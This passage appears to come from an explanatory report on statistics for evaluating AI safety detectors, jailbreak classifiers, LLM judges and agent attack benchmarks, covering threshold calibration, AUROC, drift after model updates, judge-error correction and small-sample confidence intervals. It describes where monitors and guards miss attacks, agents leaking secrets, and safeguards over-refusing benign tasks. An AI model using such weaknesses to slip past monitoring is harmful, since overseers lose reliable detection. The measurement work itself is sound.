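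A small benign set also limits which false-positive rates can be measured, because with n cases the rate moves in steps of 1/n. Ali and colleagues wanted to report their classifier's detection rate at 1% false positives, but their test set had 362 benign proteins, so the steps were 0.276%. Three false positives gave 0.829% and four gave 1.105%. They reported the result at four, which was nearer to 1%, and stated the realised rate. Detection was 71% at three false positives and 72% at four, so the choice hardly mattered. With 100 benign cases, a rate of exactly 1% is attainable, but it means one flagged case. Ali and colleagues point out that even zero false positives in 100 is consistent with a true rate of almost 3%.

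### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

The Beta calculation assumes that calibration cases resemble the traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. Most of the detectors in the study detect jailbreaks from the internal workings of the model that receives the prompt. One of these, MTK, compares the model's internal response to a new prompt with its responses to 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. The researchers set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then ran the detectors on benign prompts that real users had sent to chatbots.

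When Tehabsim and colleagues checked MTK on Llama 2, its rate stayed close to 5% on held-out Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts, its rate was 23.6% for Llama 2, 11.6% for Llama 3, 27.2% for Mistral and 25.2% for Vicuna. They estimate that sampling error in the calibration set could plausibly produce rates up to about 9%, so it can't explain these results. Across five detectors and four models, 16 of the 20 rates on ToxicChat were above that limit. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 exceeded the 5% target, though some only barely.

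A larger Dolly sample wouldn't have solved the problem. MTK had fewer false positives when the researchers calibrated it on equally small samples from ToxicChat than when they used the Dolly threshold. This is partly because some of MTK's benign reference prompts also came from Dolly. No prompt appeared in both sets, but Dolly prompts still got unusually low scores, which lowered the threshold. Detectors that used no Dolly references also exceeded the target, so differences between curated and real prompts probably matter too.

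Poor calibration can also change which detector appears best. The table shows results for Llama 2, with false positives measured on held-out ToxicChat prompts and detection averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks. Every threshold was meant to give a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | False positives, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught | False positives, ToxicChat threshold | Jailbreaks caught |
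|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

With thresholds from Dolly, MTK looks almost 20 points better than GradSafe at the same intended false-positive rate, but it flagged three times as many harmless prompts as GradSafe did. With thresholds from ToxicChat, the realised false-positive rates are close, and GradSafe leads by almost 13 points. Tehabsim and colleagues say that their results are not a ranking of detectors, partly because they had to adapt some of them. The reversal still shows why a table should give the realised rate as well as the intended one.

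A threshold based on the wrong kind of text can also make a detector look worse than it is. Karne and Balaji's main thresholds came from 10,000 chat prompts, none of which were robot instructions. At those thresholds, Llama Guard 3 flagged 33% of the requests that mentioned the harm as a fact. With the threshold based on the 71 robot instructions, it flagged 84%. It flagged none of the 51 harmless control instructions at either threshold, so the chat threshold had been too strict for this kind of text.

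### Why AUROC is no substitute

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a detector that scores every harmful case above every benign one and 0.5 for guessing.

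AUROC gives equal weight to all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, while most deployments could tolerate only the lowest few percent. A detector that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 5%, and everything above that rate, has an AUROC of 0.95. That looks excellent, but the detector would give no protection to a company that can accept a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss almost every attack at a given threshold. On one family of jailbreaks against Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only one of 500 prompts at the threshold set for 5% false positives. On the same family against Llama 2, it caught 11.4% when its actual false-positive rate was 5.4% and 100% when the rate was 7.6%. Sampling error in a set of 200 calibration cases could produce either false-positive rate, so chance could determine whether the reported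 detection rate was 11.4% or 100%. In cases like this, the true-positive rate over a range of false-positive rates is much more informative than the true-positive rate at a single one.

AUROC can also rank detectors in the wrong order for a given false-positive rate. On Llama 3, MTK had a higher average AUROC than the linear probe (0.962 against 0.938). But at thresholds set for 1% false positives, MTK caught 17.4% of jailbreaks and the linear probe caught 41.6%.

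AUROC is still useful for finding out why a detector fails. If it is close to 0.5, the scores barely separate attacks from benign cases, and moving the threshold won't help much. If AUROC is high but detection is low, the scores do separate most cases, and the problem is the threshold or the few benign cases that score highest. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting AUROC alongside the true-positive rate at a strict limit on false positives for each family of attacks.

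### When the underlying model changes

A threshold can also go out of date. The linear probe in the table is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, so when a developer replaces the model, the probe receives different activations for the same prompt. Shire and Kim trained such probes, set their thresholds for 1% false positives, then swapped in a later version of the model, changing nothing else.

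The largest change came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC fell by only 0.0058, so a team that monitored AUROC would have concluded that the probe still worked.

Suppose, for example, that benign scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is set for a 1% false-positive rate. If an update raises every score by 1, benign and harmful alike, the false-positive rate rises to about 9%. The ranking of the cases stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. In Shire and Kim's data, both the average and the spread of the scores changed, and together these changes accounted for most of the drift.

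Drift can also make a detector flag too few prompts. After an update from one instruction-following version of Mistral 7B to the next, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and its false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous level. AUROC again barely changed.

This was more common in one group of updates than in another. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons that were mostly between a base model and its instruction-following version. In a second group of nine, mostly between successive instruction-following versions, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The second group is closer to what a company running a chatbot would experience. But the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the better result to the kind of update.

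A company can easily correct the threshold if it has kept its calibration set. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98% and 1.02% in all nine comparisons of the first group, against a target of 1%. For the Mistral base model, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update it caught 79.1%, but it also flagged 15% of benign prompts. With the threshold reset, it caught 35.1%, so comparing 39.6% with 79.1% would have wrongly suggested that the update doubled the probe's ability to detect harm.

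The stored prompts have to be benign. If ten of the 1,000 are harmful prompts with very high scores, they make up the entire 1% allowed above the threshold and push it above all the benign scores. When Shire and Kim planted the ten worst possible prompts, the reset probe caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

If a detector reads only text and runs separately from the protected model, changing that model doesn't change the detector's score for a given text. Updating the detector can still change its scores, so its false-positive rate applies only to one version of the detector at one threshold.

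### Scores that leave no useful threshold

Matching false-positive rates requires scores that vary. Some newer guards are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and their score is usually the probability the model assigns to the verdict "harmful". The reasoning has usually determined the verdict by then. Na found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were practically 0 or 1.

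Suppose that 5% of benign cases and 85% of harmful cases score exactly 1, the highest score. A threshold of 1 gives a false-positive rate of 5%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. No threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1% and keeps most of the detections. Limiting the false-positive rate to 1% left the guard that Na tested with only about a tenth of its true positives.

Tiny differences between scores near 1 are of little use. Karne and Balaji also tested gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard from OpenAI that reasons about a written policy. Its threshold had to be within 0.00000001 of 1 to flag 1% of benign chat prompts, and at that threshold some verdicts changed from run to run. They ran it three times on each instruction and used the majority verdict. Under one of the two policies they tried, 11 of the 51 most openly harmful instructions got different verdicts in different runs.

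As a workaround, researchers could run the guard several times and use the share of "harmful" verdicts as its score. This would probably produce few intermediate scores for the guard in Na's tests, because making it reason again changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. It is better to leave such a guard at its own operating point and adjust the other detectors to match it, as Ali and colleagues did with the language models. If the guard flags 5% of benign cases, researchers can set every adjustable detector to flag 5% as well and compare how many harmful cases each one catches. The comparison shows which detector is better at that rate, but a company that can tolerate only 1% false positives would still have to rule the guard out.

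## How do errors in the scoring change a reported rate?

A judge can miss a real violation or mark a clean run as one, so it has its own true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), just as a detector does. If a system really breaks the rule in a share v of its trials, the judge correctly marks TPR × v of all trials and wrongly marks FPR × (1 − v). The expected reported rate is the sum of the two:

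reported rate = TPR × v + FPR × (1 − v)

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of trials and the judge catches 95% of the violations. If the judge also wrongly flags 0.5% of clean trials as violations, the reported rate is 0.95% + 0.495%, or about 1.4%. If it wrongly flags 3% of them, the reported rate is 0.95% + 2.97%, or about 3.9%. Two benchmarks could report rates that differ almost threefold for identical behaviour, even though the worse judge scores about 97% of trials correctly.

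When violations are this rare, the judge's false positives change the reported rate much more than its misses do. A judge that caught only 75% of the violations would lower the reported rate by 0.2 points. Misses outweigh false positives only when the true rate is above FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 37.5% for the judge with the 3% false-positive rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same threshold for language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect.

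False positives also make improvements look smaller. If a developer halved the agent's violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, the rate reported by the worse judge would fall only from 3.9% to 3.5%.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Using the same judge for every system can still distort the comparison if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed equally often and the judge is equally accurate on both, but the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60. The table shows the judge's error rates, which can be calculated from those figures.

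| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate of attacks | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

False positives and missed cases both lower a judge's accuracy, but they offset each other in a reported rate. The judge misses more cases than it wrongly flags on system A, which makes that system's reported rate too low, while the reverse happens on system B and makes its rate too high.

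Something similar happens with real judges. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made the same mistake on other models. The choice of attack can also matter, because attacks that add strings of gibberish to a request may produce more nonsensical responses, which some common judges wrongly count as successes.

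Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges on identical outputs. In one part of the study, they used GCG, which adds a string of characters to a request, on 520 harmful requests each to Llama 2 and Llama 3. According to the first author's labels, the attack succeeded 22 times on Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 times on Llama 3 (5.0%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Among the judges, the HarmBench classifier reported 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool reported 3.5% and 7.7%. The choice of judge could therefore determine whether a paper called Llama 3 safer or more dangerous than Llama 2.

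The published counts show where these gaps came from. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 labelled successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3. Most of the successes it missed on Llama 3 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged 11 of Llama 2's other responses and 34 of Llama 3's. Nearly all of those 34 were refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or weapons. The tool reads the response without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. Only the gap from OpenAI's tool remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

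### Correcting a reported rate

Researchers who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the judge with the 3% false-positive rate, it gives (3.92 − 3) ÷ (95 − 3), or 1.0%. The other judge's 1.445% also becomes 1.0%, so the two benchmarks now give the same rate. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the correction brings both systems' rates back to 50%.

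The correction works in that example only because it uses separate error rates for each system. If researchers had checked the judge on a mixed sample, half from each system, they would have found a true-positive rate of 83% and a false-positive rate of 23%. Correcting both scores with those rates would give 38% for system A and 62% for system B, widening the gap from 14 points to 23 even though the systems are equally vulnerable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Anyone reporting corrected rates should state whether this assumption was checked.

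Researchers estimate a judge's error rates from runs that people have labelled. Suppose people label 200 runs as clean and the judge marks six of them as violations. The estimated false-positive rate is 3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. If the reported rate is 3.9%, a false-positive rate of 1.4% implies a true violation rate of 2.7%, while any false-positive rate above 3.9% implies a true rate below zero. Running the benchmark more times wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the 200 labels.

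Lee, Zeng and colleagues therefore include the labels in the interval. With R for the reported rate, n for the number of trials, c for the number of labelled clean runs and h for the number of labelled violations, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

variance = [R(1 − R) ÷ n + (1 − v)² × FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ c + v² × TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ h] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

With 1,000 trials and 200 labelled runs of each kind, the standard error in the example is about 1.5 percentage points. Ignoring the uncertainty in the judge's error rates would give a standard error of 0.7 points and an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Almost four fifths of the variance comes from the labelled clean runs and practically none from the labelled violations, because v² is only 0.0001. Labelling 2,000 clean runs instead of 200 would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues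 suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, perhaps ten runs of each kind, and then choosing the mix of further labels that narrows the interval most.

Simulation can also produce such an interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. In a labelled sample, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new error rates for the model, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

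Other methods start from the violation rate in the labelled sample and adjust it by the difference between how often the judge marks violations in the full benchmark and in the sample. These methods can give narrower intervals, but Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that they can be biased when the sample differs from the benchmark. When violations are rare, researchers may create such a difference by deliberately labelling extra violations to have enough of them. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works with such a sample as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in the sample and the benchmark.

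The correction becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close. If they differ by only ten points, the formula multiplies any error in the reported rate by ten. The correction also needs enough positive and negative labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommended titles that weren't in a catalogue. For films, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labelling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which probably biased their labels towards it and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

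The correction also can't help when a judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored a transaction agent in production and caught about a fifth of the kinds of problems that people found. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. When the reported rate is zero, the formula can only return zero or less. The reviewers found these defects by reading conversations the judge had passed, so a team that sends people only the flagged cases would have missed them all.

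### Judges that apply different criteria

The correction estimates what the human labellers would have reported, so it can't make two benchmarks comparable if their labellers define harm differently. Many researchers don't say which definition they use. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

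The table compares four of the eight judges with the human labels on all 1,040 GCG responses. The first author counted 48 of these responses (4.6%) as successes. The reported rates are calculated from the counts.

| Judge | Labelled successes caught (of 48) | Other responses marked (of 992) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
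| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's tool comes closest to the human rate because its misses and false positives largely cancelled out. It missed 35 of the 48 successes and agreed with the labels less than any other judge in the study. A judge may therefore match the human rate while being wrong about most of the violations, and the match could disappear on another model.

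Some of these disagreements are mistakes, such as marking a refusal as harmful. Others arise because the scorers use different criteria. The search for refusal phrases counts any response without one as a success, including an obviously joking news story about a pizza-powered Tesla. The human labeler counted fake news only if it had a plausible harmful consequence, but counted responses that gave steps for weapons or hacking even if the steps wouldn't work. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. Because one person made the labels using one of several reasonable guidelines, Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point and not as the truth.

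The cut-off can matter as much as the judge. On one judge's scale of 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. Wan and colleagues advise researchers to report the judge's prompt, version and cut-off, and to consider showing results from more than one judge. Using a second judge adds little work because the responses already exist, and it would have exposed the contradiction over Llama 3 immediately.

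Agents' transcripts are longer, which makes them harder to judge. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, government institutes from several countries tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Human annotators then checked the verdicts of two language models used as judges. One model's verdicts differed from the annotators' in about 23% of cases, and the other's in about 28%. In most languages the models were more lenient than the annotators, which would make the violation rates based on their verdicts too low.

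A single disagreement rate isn't enough to correct a reported violation rate, because it doesn't separate misses from false positives. If the true violation rate were 60% and the judge were wrong about 23% of all runs, the reported rate could be anywhere from 37%, if every error was a miss, to 83%, if every error was a false positive.

### Final state or transcript?

For many agent violations, researchers can check what happened instead of asking a judge to interpret the transcript, but a check that searches the wrong output can still produce false positives. To test whether agents leaked passwords and keys, one developer used a rule that searched the output of every tool. The rule flagged any agent that read a file containing a secret, even though reading such files was often part of the assigned work. The developer reported a 93% false-positive rate, without giving the denominator, and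 fixed the problem by searching only command output and what the agent wrote to files.

Benchmarks also differ in what they accept as evidence. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a judge reads a plain-language description of a successful attack, such as the agent sending an email to a certain address. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) counts an attack only when evidence such as the final state of the files or a record of network activity confirms the effect. An agent that agrees to send a stolen file but fails because of a network error has committed no violation under *EvoRiskBench*'s rule. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent would misbehave might reasonably count the attempt.

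REDAgentBench, by Chen and colleagues, has 1,661 attack cases and verifies harm from service receipts and changes in the final state. According to *REDAgentBench* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, judging from transcripts gave attack success rates 7.73 to 11.72 percentage points lower than checking the state of the environment. The average attack success rate was 65.7%. If the transcript judges raised no false alarms, a gap of that size would mean they caught between 82% and 88% of the violations at that average rate. A benchmark scored from transcripts could therefore make an agent look about ten points safer than one scored from the environment's state, even if the agent behaved the same way in both.

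Transcript judges can also credit agents with actions that never took place. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes a simulated emergency department in which agents order tests and treatments. Dent wrote code to check 44 criteria, previously judged by a language model, against the log of the agent's tool calls. The code and the judge agreed on 76.1% of verdicts. In 73% of the 63 disagreements, the judge had passed the agent and cited tool calls that were not in the log. Dent attributed only about 8% of the disagreements to faults in the new checks.

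In HealthCraft, a precaution against self-grading also made two rates harder to compare. Dent had GPT judge Claude's runs and Claude judge GPT's, so each system had a different judge. On 100 runs that were graded twice, the verdicts agreed only moderately. The safety-failure rates were 27.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34.0% for GPT-5.4. Part of that gap could come from one judge being stricter than the other, although code, not a judge model, checks many of the safety criteria. Using a third company's model to judge both systems would avoid self-grading and give them the same judge, but that model could still make different mistakes on each.

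State checks can also miss violations. An agent that deletes a record and then restores it leaves the final state unchanged, so the check also needs to cover the log. Leaking a password in a reply may also leave the environment unchanged. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark for automated attack tools, therefore counts a credential as disclosed only if the protected value appears in a reply that the attacker can see. Its checks look for specified violations, so an attack counted as unsuccessful may still have caused some other harm. Such checks usually have very few false positives, but their true-positive rate depends on how many kinds of violation the designers included.

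## What can a rate from a few benign trials show?

Correct scoring doesn't help much when there are very few trials. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, compared their safeguard, ReDiR, with two earlier ones, MAGE and ToolShield. All three protect agents against attackers who split a harmful job into several harmless-looking requests. Dai and colleagues also tested whether the safeguards interfered with ordinary work, using 50 benign tasks. They counted a task as a false positive if the safeguard caused at least one unnecessary refusal.

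| Type of task | Benign tasks | No safeguard | MAGE | ToolShield | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL database | 10 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Terminal commands | 10 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Notion documents | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Dai and colleagues conclude that ReDiR doesn't over-refuse and that MAGE transfers less consistently to new tools. But the 30% and 20% rates represent only three and two tasks out of ten, and the table has no confidence intervals.

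With ten tasks, the rate moves in steps of 10 percentage points, so a safeguard that wrongly refuses 2% of such tasks will score either 0% or at least 10%. Readers can use these steps to check a paper's numbers. Dai and colleagues write that a follow-up experiment used ten benign tasks of each of three types, but some of their results for file tasks are 5.0%, which ten tasks can't produce. The totals are consistent with 20 file tasks and ten of each of the other two types.

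### The binomial model

Suppose that researchers pick benign tasks at random from a large collection, and that a safeguard would wrongly refuse a share p of the collection. This p is the true false-positive rate. Each task they pick has a probability p of being a false positive, even if the safeguard always refuses some tasks and never refuses others. If the picks are independent, the number of false positives among n tasks follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly x false positives is

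P(x) = [n! ÷ (x! × (n − x)!)] × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

The part in square brackets counts the ways to choose which x tasks are false positives, and the rest is the probability of each way. With no false positives, the formula becomes (1 − p)^n. A safeguard that wrongly refuses 10% of database tasks therefore has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of a perfect score on ten of them. The chance is 11% if it wrongly refuses 20%, and 3% if it wrongly refuses 30%.

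The zeros in the table are therefore compatible with fairly high false-positive rates, and a confidence interval shows how high. If researchers repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The percentage that do contain it is called the method's coverage.

Benchmark tasks are rarely chosen at random, and if some of them repeat or closely resemble each other, the intervals below will usually be too narrow.

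### Why the usual interval fails

Most textbooks teach the Wald interval, which assumes that observed rates follow a bell curve around the true rate:

observed rate ± z × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. When a safeguard refuses 0 of 10 tasks, the observed rate is zero, so the part after the ± sign is zero too. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten tasks can't prove that the safeguard never makes a mistake. For 2 of 10, it runs from −4.8% to 44.8%, although a negative rate is impossible.

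Zero counts are common when the true rate is low. At a true rate of 5%, 60% of ten-task tests have no false positives, and their zero-width intervals all miss the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 40% of the time.

Adding trials does not always improve the Wald interval's coverage. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that, at a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises to 94.5% with 591 trials and drops to 79.2% with 592. It drops because the interval for a sample with exactly one event ends at about 2.96 ÷ n, which is just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one event, and the extra trial makes all of their intervals miss the true rate.

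Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when researchers expect at least five events. Brown and colleagues show that its coverage can still fall to 87% under that condition, even in very large samples.

### Deriving the Wilson interval

The Wald interval fails because it estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate, which can be zero by luck. The score test instead takes each possible true rate p in turn and uses the uncertainty that p would imply. With p̂ for the observed rate x ÷ n, the test accepts p if

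|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The Wilson interval consists of every p that this test accepts, which is what statisticians mean by inverting a test. Brown and colleagues trace it to a 1927 paper by Edwin B. Wilson. To find its ends, we square both sides, multiply by n and collect the terms:

(n + z²)p² − (2x + z²)p + x² ÷ n ≤ 0

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and the accepted rates lie between its two solutions:

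limits = [x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²)

For a 95% interval, z² is 3.841. MAGE's 2 false positives in 10 terminal tasks give:

1. x + z²/2 = 2 + 1.921 = 3.921
2. x(n − x)/n + z²/4 = 1.6 + 0.960 = 2.560, and the square root is 1.600
3. z × 1.600 = 3.136
4. n + z² = 13.841
5. lower limit = (3.921 − 3.136) ÷ 13.841 = 5.7%
6. upper limit = (3.921 + 3.136) ÷ 13.841 = 51.0%

For MAGE's 3 of 10 database tasks, the same steps give (4.921 ± 3.429) ÷ 13.841, or 10.8% to 60.3%. When x is 0, the square root is z/2, so the formula becomes (z²/2 ± z²/2) ÷ (n + z²). The lower limit is zero and the upper limit is

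z² ÷ (n + z²)

For 0 of 10, the upper limit is 3.841 ÷ 13.841, or 27.8%. The zeros for ToolShield and ReDiR on ten database tasks therefore don't rule out that either safeguard wrongly refuses a quarter of such tasks. For 0 of the 20 file tasks, the upper limit is 16.1%.

Pooling the four groups gives somewhat more precise results. ReDiR had no false positives in 50 tasks (0% to 7.1%), and MAGE had five (4.3% to 21.4%). These pooled rates apply to a mix with 40% file tasks. Judging whether the gap could be due to chance requires a test of the difference. Dai and colleagues have other evidence that MAGE interferes more. On AgentDojo, MAGE reduced the share of benign tasks completed for all three models they tested, from 83.5% to 69.1% for Qwen3.5-9B. MAGE probably disrupts ordinary work more than ReDiR, but ten tasks of each type are too few to show whether its problem is worse with databases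 than with terminals.

### How the other intervals compare

The table gives 95% two-sided intervals for the three counts, with limits below zero set to zero except in the Wald row.

| Method | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −4.8% to 44.8% | 1.6% to 58.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 27.8% | 5.7% to 51.0% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0% to 32.1% | 4.6% to 52.1% | 10.3% to 60.8% |
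| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 30.8% | 2.5% to 55.6% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 28.5% | 6.0% to 51.8% | 10.9% to 61.0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 21.7% | 4.4% to 50.3% | 9.3% to 60.6% |

The Agresti–Coull interval is a Wald interval computed after adding z²/2 false positives and z²/2 correct passes to the data. For a 95% interval, this is close to adding two of each. The Agresti–Coull interval is never shorter than the Wilson interval. For more than 40 trials, Brown and colleagues recommend it because it is simple and nearly identical to the better methods. For 40 or fewer, they recommend Wilson or Jeffreys.

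The Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer events would have a 2.5% probability. For 0 of 10, this means solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives 30.8%. Statisticians often call the method exact because it guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate. Its actual coverage can be much higher than 95%, which makes its intervals wider than they need to be. Brown and colleagues consider it "wastefully conservative" for anyone who doesn't strictly require the guarantee, though a regulator who has to defend a limit in court might well require it.

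A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate is before the test. Under a uniform prior, all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible. After x events in n trials, this prior is updated to a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Both priors are meant to be neutral, but their upper limits for 0 of 10 differ by almost seven percentage points. Brown and colleagues find the Jeffreys upper limit for a zero count too low, so their modified version uses the Clopper–Pearson limit instead.

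Because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using a prior that reflects what people already know. Suppose similar safeguards have wrongly refused about 2% of such tasks. A Beta(1, 49) prior has an average of 2%, and ten tasks with no wrong refusals lower the average to 1.7%. A company could reasonably use that estimate for its own decision, but it would mislead readers of a published comparison, because most of the information would come from other safeguards.

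*The Role of Informative Priors* also warns that cautious limits can cause problems in later calculations. If a company used the 27.8% limit as its estimate when deciding how many reviewers to hire, it would probably hire far too many.

### Where Wilson's coverage falls short

The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average, but it can be much lower when the true rate is close to zero. Suppose the true false positive rate is 1.7% and researchers run ten trials. In 84% of such tests, they see no false positives, and the interval from 0% to 27.8% contains the true rate. In the other 16%, they see at least one, and the interval starts at 1.8% or higher, so it misses the true rate. Coverage is therefore only 84%.

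Brown and colleagues show that this dip persists in large samples but moves to true rates closer to zero, with coverage of 83.8% near 0.1765 ÷ n. In large samples where the expected number of events is at least one, the lowest coverage is about 92%, compared with 86% for the Wald interval.

Every miss in this example is an overestimate, so the dip can make a good safeguard look worse than it is. Brown and colleagues correct this by reducing the lower limit when there are few events, for example from 1.8% to 0.5% for 1 of 10. The upper limit after no events has a smaller problem. At a true rate of 27.8%, the probability of no events in ten trials is 3.9%, which is above the 2.5% that a strict two-sided limit would allow, so the Clopper–Pearson limit is a little higher.

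Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated language-model tests. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the Wald interval's bell curve.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0% to 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They repeated the experiment five times.

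Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior had close to the intended coverage at every test size. Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. Wald intervals contained the true rate too rarely, with coverage of 92.5% even at 100 questions. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did badly on small tests. If all ten trials are clean, every resample is clean too, so the interval has zero width.

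The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, so it understates the problem for safety benchmarks, where true rates are often near zero. With 100 trials and a true rate of 1%, the Wald interval's coverage is only about 63%, while Wilson's is 92%. The main simulation also favoured the Bayesian interval, because its prior matched the distribution from which Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates. When they tried other distributions, its coverage was generally no worse than the Wald interval's, which can be poor.

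For a single rate, the choice between the Wilson interval and the better Bayesian intervals matters little. Wilson is more practical because anyone can calculate it from two counts without having to agree on a prior.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

After a clean result, people often want only an upper limit. A one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of 5%:

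(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized it in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for interpreting complication rates of zero, but only with more than 30 cases. With ten trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact one-sided limit is 25.9%.

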